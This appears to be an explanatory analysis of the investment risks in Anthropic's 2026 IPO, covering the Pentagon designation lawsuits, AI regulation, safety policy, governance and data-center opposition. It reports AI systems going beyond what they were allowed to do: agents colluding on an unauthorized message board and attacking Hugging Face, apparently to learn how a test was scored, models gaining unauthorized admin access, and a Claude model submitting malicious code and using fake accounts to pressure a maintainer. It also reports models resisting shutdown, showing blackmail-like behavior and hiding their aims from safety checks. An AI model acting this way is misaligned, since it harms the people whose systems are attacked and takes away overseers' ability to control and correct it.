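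Anthropic's public position was conciliatory. After losing in April, it said that its focus remained on "working productively with the government". Rao may have repeated this in August, but this is a guess. His best argument would have been that the run rate had more than quadrupled since February despite the administration's actions. That growth showed that customers had not left, but investors could not infer from it what would happen if the government took a flagship model offline for months.

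### Two courts, opposite answers

Both rulings arrived before the prospectus did, and they conflicted.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law the Pentagon used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Suspended the designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Refused to suspend the designation |
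| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Struck down the designation |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The 2018 act | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin decided that Anthropic did not fit this description. The 2018 act is broader and includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that this definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252.

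The judges also emphasized different facts about how Claude works. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using the same model forever, so Anthropic can shape Claude's behavior again with each new version. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles whether the Pentagon's tests would catch an unwanted change. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why they wouldn't.

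The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. There is evidence for both conclusions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance, and Hegseth threatened the designation only if the company rejected his terms, which supports the majority's conclusion. But Michael cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk, and an ordinary contract dispute does not require a ban on all business with the other side.

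The risk to shareholders depends on whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing contract terms. If it punished the speech, competitors who say less are fairly safe, and Anthropic could reduce its own risk by being quieter. If it punished the refusal, any AI company that turns down a contract term could be punished next. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only deceptive and subversive acts.

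The label that survived covers the use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems by the department or its contractors. This roughly matches the narrower and less expensive of Rao's two scenarios. A loss of hundreds of millions of dollars would have been less than 2% of the roughly $50 billion Anthropic was on course to take in during 2026. Cautious contractors may still avoid Claude elsewhere, but their lawyers can now cite a ruling that struck down Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

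### What Anthropic told investors in October

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its views on AI regulation and safety could subject it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said that its positions and its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential political figures, and that the government might investigate it or apply rules to it selectively. Officials might also treat it worse in government contracts or visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The prospectus does not name Trump, who had mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel" in September.

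The warning is similar to Lin's explanation that the company's opinions caused the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy and expected to continue doing both, so anyone who bought the shares was accepting that risk.

Besides the Pentagon case and the possible return of export controls, Anthropic disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. It also mentioned the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, which affects its competitors as well.

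### The lawsuits by December

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

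The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and granting a rehearing would not by itself lift the label.

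The California case was not necessarily over either. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's August decision, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight that ruling too. WIRED expected the appeals in the two cases to take years, so investors who bought shares in November may not learn for a long time which court was right.

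## New laws and rules for AI companies

The Pentagon's label applied only to Anthropic and gave its competitors an opportunity. A general AI law also applies to OpenAI and Google, so it changes Anthropic's competitive position less. It can still raise costs for all three companies or keep a product off the market. No source reports what Anthropic told investors about regulation in August.

Rolfes told Morningstar that regulation was not a hurdle "per se", because it only sets policies that a company has to follow in each country. This fairly described the laws enacted by that month, but not some proposals in Washington.

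### The rules in August 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
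| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company that offers such a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

**California.** SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, which doesn't include shareholders' losses. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring,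 even if nobody is hurt.

The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk. This matters for Anthropic because it advertises its caution heavily.

SB 53 may not cover most of what Anthropic sells, however. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, a disclosure noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A later clarification on X said that this included reinforcement learning, which California also counts. "Most" suggests that at least one model exceeded SB 53's threshold, so Anthropic presumably still counts as a frontier developer. But the law requires a risk summary only for new models above it. California's Department of Technology must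 recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the two maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

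New York differs from California mainly in who enforces the rules. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules for AI developers, so the requirements could grow without new legislation. Large developers must file disclosure statements and help pay the regulator's costs, according to BillTrack50. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026).

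The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, developers must document the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which gives it a recognized way to show that it complies.

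These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, eight days before the Journal's story. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The extra time does little for Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from newer models.

### The federal effort to override state laws

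On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to override one.

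In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The state laws were therefore still in force when investors met Rao.

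A Senate draft that became public in September went further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and people harmed by a breach can often sue.

This would be a poor trade for shareholders, because Anthropic would escape state penalties it can easily afford but face a regulator that could stop it from selling its newest model.

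### How a rule reaches the accounts

**Compliance** is probably the smallest cost. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic had done much of the work before the law required it. Hiring another 200 compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue.

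**State fines** are tiny for a company of this size. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at July's run rate of $65 billion.

The European fine is much larger, and it grows with the company because it depends on revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue for the year as a whole was lower, so a fine in 2026 could not have exceeded about $270 million. A fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which was on course for about $50 billion:

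3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

That equals 11 days of revenue, but it is more than the $974 million operating profit Anthropic made in its best quarter. California's attorney general would need to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the same sum. But the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, and a company that cooperates is unlikely to pay the maximum.

**Delays** could cost more than any of the state fines. In early June, Trump signed an order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The review is voluntary and the order gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If Congress made such a review compulsory, it would delay American companies about equally, but their lead over Chinese developers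 would shrink. That lead was about five months in July on Epoch AI's index, so a 30-day delay would cut it by about a fifth. The loss would be smaller if the government tested a model while its developer was still testing it.

**Limits on sales** are the most expensive possibility. Under Article 93 of the EU act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The published summaries of Anthropic's prospectus don't include its European revenue, but every 10% of the July run rate is $6.5 billion a year, more than four times the largest possible fine for 2027. Anthropic had already seen in June that a government can quickly take a model off the market without a new law.

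### Why Anthropic asks for rules

Anthropic has campaigned for some regulation of its own products, which large companies usually oppose. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before the bill became law. In February 2026, it announced a donation of $20 million, less than three hours of revenue at July's run rate, to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

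Dario Amodei defended this position on X on the weekend after the Journal's story. He was answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticized Anthropic on a podcast that David Sacks cohosts (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei wrote that whether regulation helps large companies depends on its content. Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue or models below a certain capability. Amodei also argued that AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running the best models takes so much computing power.

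Sacks called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". On this view, the company uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open models. Sacks predicted that a federal AI agency, a "DMV for AI", would delay models in long approval queues and put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not accept the same limits.

Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. Restaurants must follow many rules, which is probably easier for large chains than for small ones, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. China also has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labeling AI-generated content.

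The restaurant comparison isn't very convincing, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a city with 3,000 restaurants can lose a few with little effect, while there may be fewer than ten companies at the frontier of AI. SB 53 is better evidence for Amodei's position, at least for startups. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents, and the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

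SB 53 takes a larger share of revenue from a medium-sized company than from Anthropic. If complying cost $20 million a year regardless of size, a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 4% of its revenue on it, and Anthropic would spend 0.04%. The European act has a similar effect because its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. For any company that earns less than €500 million, €15 million is more than 3% of revenue.

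Sacks' objection is stronger against the mandatory safety tests that Amodei requested in July. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the developer of an open-weight model would need to be more certain than Anthropic that its model is safe before releasing it. This may be a good reason to test open models more carefully, but doing so would also protect Anthropic's prices.

Anthropic's motive for supporting new rules matters less to investors than the effect on its business. The rules it had supported by August cost it very little, and some would burden its competitors more. Its advocacy was a bigger risk than the rules because it made enemies in Washington.

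### The White House accord

Six weeks after that argument, the administration adopted a mild version of what Anthropic wanted. On September 29, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

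The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House published these dates on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now appears in place of its subsidiary xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
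| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The accord should still suit Anthropic's shareholders, because it costs little, Anthropic's main American competitors accept the same terms, and nobody gains the power to delay a model's release.

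Investors may worry more about the people running the task force. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and wrote the memo calling Anthropic a risk. When the task force began work in October, it told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

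Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the accord binding. California law could make part of it enforceable sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors. If Anthropic adds the new auditor to its framework and then fails to follow through, the state's attorney general could sue, even though the promise to the White House was voluntary.

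## AI safety as a risk to investors

The safety laws in force by August cost Anthropic little, but a serious accident with one of its models could cost it far more than any state fine. Investors had three reasons to worry: a Claude model might cause harm and expose Anthropic to lawsuits, Anthropic might delay a product or limit its sale to prevent such harm, and AI might endanger people on a scale too large for share prices to reflect.

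No account of the August meetings mentions these worries or any answer to them from Rao. The evidence that they mattered to investors comes from analysts. In September, Morningstar asked PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes about the steady news of AI models "going rogue". Rolfes called this a real investment risk, but an operational one that grows as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. It might hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches or lost trust among business customers. Stronger safeguards might also limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

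Rolfes set aside the "science-fiction" version of the problem, but others in the financial press addressed it. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 10, 2026), Semafor wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk that the company might end civilization.

### When Anthropic holds a model back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the company's own rules for dangerous models. The original idea was that a model with more dangerous abilities needs stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the abilities arrive before the safeguards. Shareholders could fairly have taken this as a promise to halt the business at an unpredictable time.

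Anthropic loosened that promise on February 24, 2026. According to *the trust*, an anonymous online essay, the company would now stop only if it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was material. The reasoning is that a pause might not make anyone safer if a rival is ahead. Anthropic also argued that the strictest safeguards needed coordination across the industry. Another reason, which Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave internally, was that the strict rule had put pressure on staff to play down what a model could do, because a high assessment might have stopped their work.

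The policy still ties decisions about models to an assessment of their risks, which Anthropic sets out in Risk Reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. It adds that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Claude adds little to the risk that other companies' models create anyway.

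Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that a team tests every model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. It then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos, its model that finds security holes, to selected partners in a program called Glasswing. On June 2 it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without similar safeguards, so it was limiting sales while it still had little competition. But the program also introduced Claude to large organizations that might later buy its other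 models, so the restriction may have cost Anthropic less than it seems.

Sharma suggests that finance chiefs calculate the effect of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. As a rough estimate for Anthropic, if a delay cost the company one quarter's growth, which was $5.4 billion in the third quarter, and growth then resumed, revenue would be $5.4 billion lower in every following quarter, or about $22 billion over a year. That is about 9% of the $249 billion in cash that Anthropic had after its November share sales, so it could afford to wait. The larger danger for shareholders is that customers would move to a competitor's newer model during the delay and stay there.

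### Does caution win customers?

Anthropic answers the worry about slower products by arguing that safety attracts customers. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company courts businesses by stressing how careful it is. This makes some sense, since a bank that lets an agent into its systems needs to know that the agent won't leak data or delete files. Rolfes thought regulated industries such as finance and healthcare would be the next test of whether Anthropic could turn customers' trust into large contracts.

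Direct evidence that Anthropic's caution helped it win customers is hard to find. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in Ramp's data, and Axios argued in July that the company's caution and refusal to bend had helped establish its lead. But Claude was also very good at programming, which is what most of the heavy users were buying, and none of the sales data separates the two explanations.

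Caution drove users away in two known cases. Ramp's economist found that data-retention rules discouraged customers from using Fable 5, although it isn't certain that Anthropic adopted the rules for safety reasons. Closed American models' safeguards against cyberattacks hindered Hugging Face's investigators while they were responding to an attack, so they had to use a Chinese model instead.

Anthropic's claim is most plausible for safety in the sense of a model that is reliable and secure in a customer's own offices. Businesses pay for that, and it is the kind of safety that costs Anthropic least. They have much less reason to pay for safety research into whether a future model might escape human control, because everyone benefits from that research whether or not they buy Claude.

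### Two incidents in July

The attackers in the Hugging Face case were AI agents that broke into the company in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

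The other incident, also in July, involved Anthropic's own model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

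Some investors could have known about the break-in at Hugging Face when they met Rao in August, and METR's findings came out that month. Investors could hardly have asked about the British test, because its findings were not published until two months later. It is unclear how much Anthropic's executives knew about the test by then.

Anthropic disclosed further cases in the October prospectus. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password and used it to become an administrator. With those powers it gathered further login details, altered the system's configuration and gained access to one person's private data. According to Anthropic, there was no sign that any of the four had been following aims outside the task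 it was given or trying to escape oversight.

That explanation is only partly reassuring for shareholders. A model that breaks into the wrong computer while doing its job can cause as much damage as one pursuing its own goals, and the computer's owner can sue in either case. The first major lawsuit was against a competitor. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Rolfes had listed legal liability as a possibility two months earlier.

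### Asking for a slowdown while selling shares

Anthropic warned about the speed of AI development throughout its preparations for the IPO. Days after its confidential submission in June, it wrote in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It said that other developers around the world would have to agree to the slowdown and that the agreement would have to be enforceable. On July 28 it joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

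Investors could read both statements before the August meetings. A sharper dispute followed in September, when an Anthropic researcher named Coxon resigned and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed. The website The State of AI quotes Hubinger as estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade, and as admitting that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

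Dario Amodei then argued in an essay for slowing development of the most advanced models, PBS News reported when Anthropic filed its prospectus a few weeks later. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators examine its models. OpenAI made similar proposals.

Critics had long called such warnings "doom marketing", meaning that Anthropic made its products sound powerful by describing them as dangerous. *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) mentions another cynical interpretation, that slowing down would let the company spend less on computing and improve its accounts. Coxon's accusation is more serious than either because it takes the warnings at face value. If Anthropic's own staff believe AI could kill everyone, it is hard to see why the company should raise record sums to build more of it.

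Anthropic replies that it can't slow AI down alone. If it stopped, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would continue, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the technology turns out. Primack adds that Anthropic might defend the IPO itself by arguing that a public company has to be more transparent and is therefore safer.

The reply is consistent, at least financially, because a company can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. If it paused alone for six months, it would have no recent models to sell, while its rivals still would. If every company paused, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and Primack notes that the existing models could still bring in a lot of revenue.

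It is less convincing about Anthropic's plans. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus centers on using AI to speed up AI research. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic committed to little that would slow it down unless the rest of the industry did the same. It was asking governments to arrange a slowdown while raising money from investors to speed up. It also had hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts that it could comfortably pay for only if revenue kept growing, so each contract raised the cost to Anthropic of accepting a slowdown, even one it had asked for.

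Investors mostly seemed unworried. Several sources told Primack in mid-September that Anthropic would probably still go public in 2026, and that the dispute had not changed its business or the demand for its shares.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic published on October 26. In SpaceX's prospectus, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Axios counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, about four and a half times as many as in the risk section of Meta's IPO filing.

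In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also reported that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. These disclosures were much more unusual than the length of the risk section. Companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

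Some of the warnings are about Anthropic's ability to detect bad behavior in its models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

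Other warnings are closer to what Rolfes had in mind. An incident at any AI company could set off a public backlash and new rules that hurt Anthropic too. A catastrophe might also cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Reporters and specialists disagreed about how frank the risk factors were. Axios called them the wildest in IPO history. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Both views can be right, because the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

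The September dispute probably did not force Anthropic to add existential risk to its prospectus at the last minute. *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Reuters had already seen a version with several pages on the subject by September 28. Omitting it would also have been legally dangerous, because shareholders could have compared the prospectus with what Amodei and Hubinger said in public. The warnings are therefore weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers as marketing, since a company that had done so for years would also have had to disclose them.

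The risk that AI causes human extinction gives investors no financial reason to choose one share or bond over another. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would every other company's shares and government bonds.

A smaller disaster would be different. Suppose someone used Claude in an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, and a court held Anthropic responsible. The company's $249 billion would cover about a quarter of it, and insurers might not cover much of the rest. Shareholders could lose their entire investment but no more, because they are not liable for the company's debts. The victims would bear the remaining losses. The share price will therefore reflect only part of the harm, even if investors estimate the risk perfectly.

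### Who decides when safety costs money

Before the prospectus, analysts did not know how much power Anthropic's founders would keep. In June, PitchBook gave the company's governance a score of 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit alongside the interests of the people its conduct affects and the company's public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

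In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain the purpose of a public benefit charter. Elon Musk offered so much money in 2022 that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Gadinis says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation. Anthropic's directors may likewise delay a profitable model on safety grounds. The charter makes that choice easier to defend in court, but it doesn't specify when a delay is warranted.

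The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure they take the purpose seriously. It has five trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the outcome and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. After the IPO, the board's seven seats work as follows.

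| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 3 | The other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share with no right to profits. The seven founders hold it through a joint company, and they keep their majority however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells.

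If the Trust wanted to delay a model that Amodei wanted to release, the trustees would have no vote unless the release relied on the argument about other companies' risks. They could replace three directors, but they would need the committee's consent to remove the fourth, who may hold the deciding vote. Gadinis concludes that the Trust can hold the company to its mission only "up to a point". Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will have real control of Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

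Amodei would take part in almost every stage of the decision. He is one of the two officials who judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, sits on the board, and is a member of the founders' company. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, who did not have "strong hopes" for the Trust after the IPO. It also quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who thinks outsiders can only choose whether to trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests.

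Ordinary shareholders have almost no way to intervene. According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if it holds at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. At the IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that would probably mean holding around $100 billion of shares. The Trust's voting trustees, the company and the founders don't have to meet this threshold.

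Investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, whether they think the company is too cautious or reckless. So far, most complaints about recklessness have come from the company's old allies. Anthropic drew early support from effective altruism, a charitable movement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for the movement, summarizes a critic's argument that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. By November 28, after the shares had begun trading, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it.

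## Public opposition to AI and data centers

In the August meetings, investors reportedly asked about both local opposition to data centers and a slowdown in construction. Americans who object to a data center near their home worry mainly about water, electricity and pollution, which are more ordinary dangers than those in Anthropic's safety warnings. These residents can vote out a county board that approves a data center, and Anthropic can't run Claude in one that the county won't permit.

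### How many people object

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026, when it surveyed 1,000 randomly selected adults on whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area to support AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% were opposed, including 48% strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

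The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a lower figure for the same months, followed by a steep rise. Its summer survey of 1,320 adult citizens had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Oppose | Favor | Neither | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February and March | 49% | 21% | about 30% | 70% |
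| Gallup | March 2–18 | 71% | 27% | not offered | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |

Most of the 22-point gap between the two spring results probably comes from the answer choices. Gallup's question had four, from strongly in favor to strongly opposed, with no neutral option (Jones, 2026). The Annenberg survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among people who took a side, the two surveys' results are almost the same. The last column shows that opposition hardened between March and July, just before Anthropic's investor meetings.

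A poll by Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, found an even larger change over a longer period. 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026) reports that 75% of Americans opposed a data center near their home by August, up from 42% a year earlier, when 43% were in favor.

Opposition spans parties and regions. In the summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed. Gallup found more opposition in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) than in the West (63%). This is awkward for developers, who have big plans in Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

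### Is it AI that people dislike?

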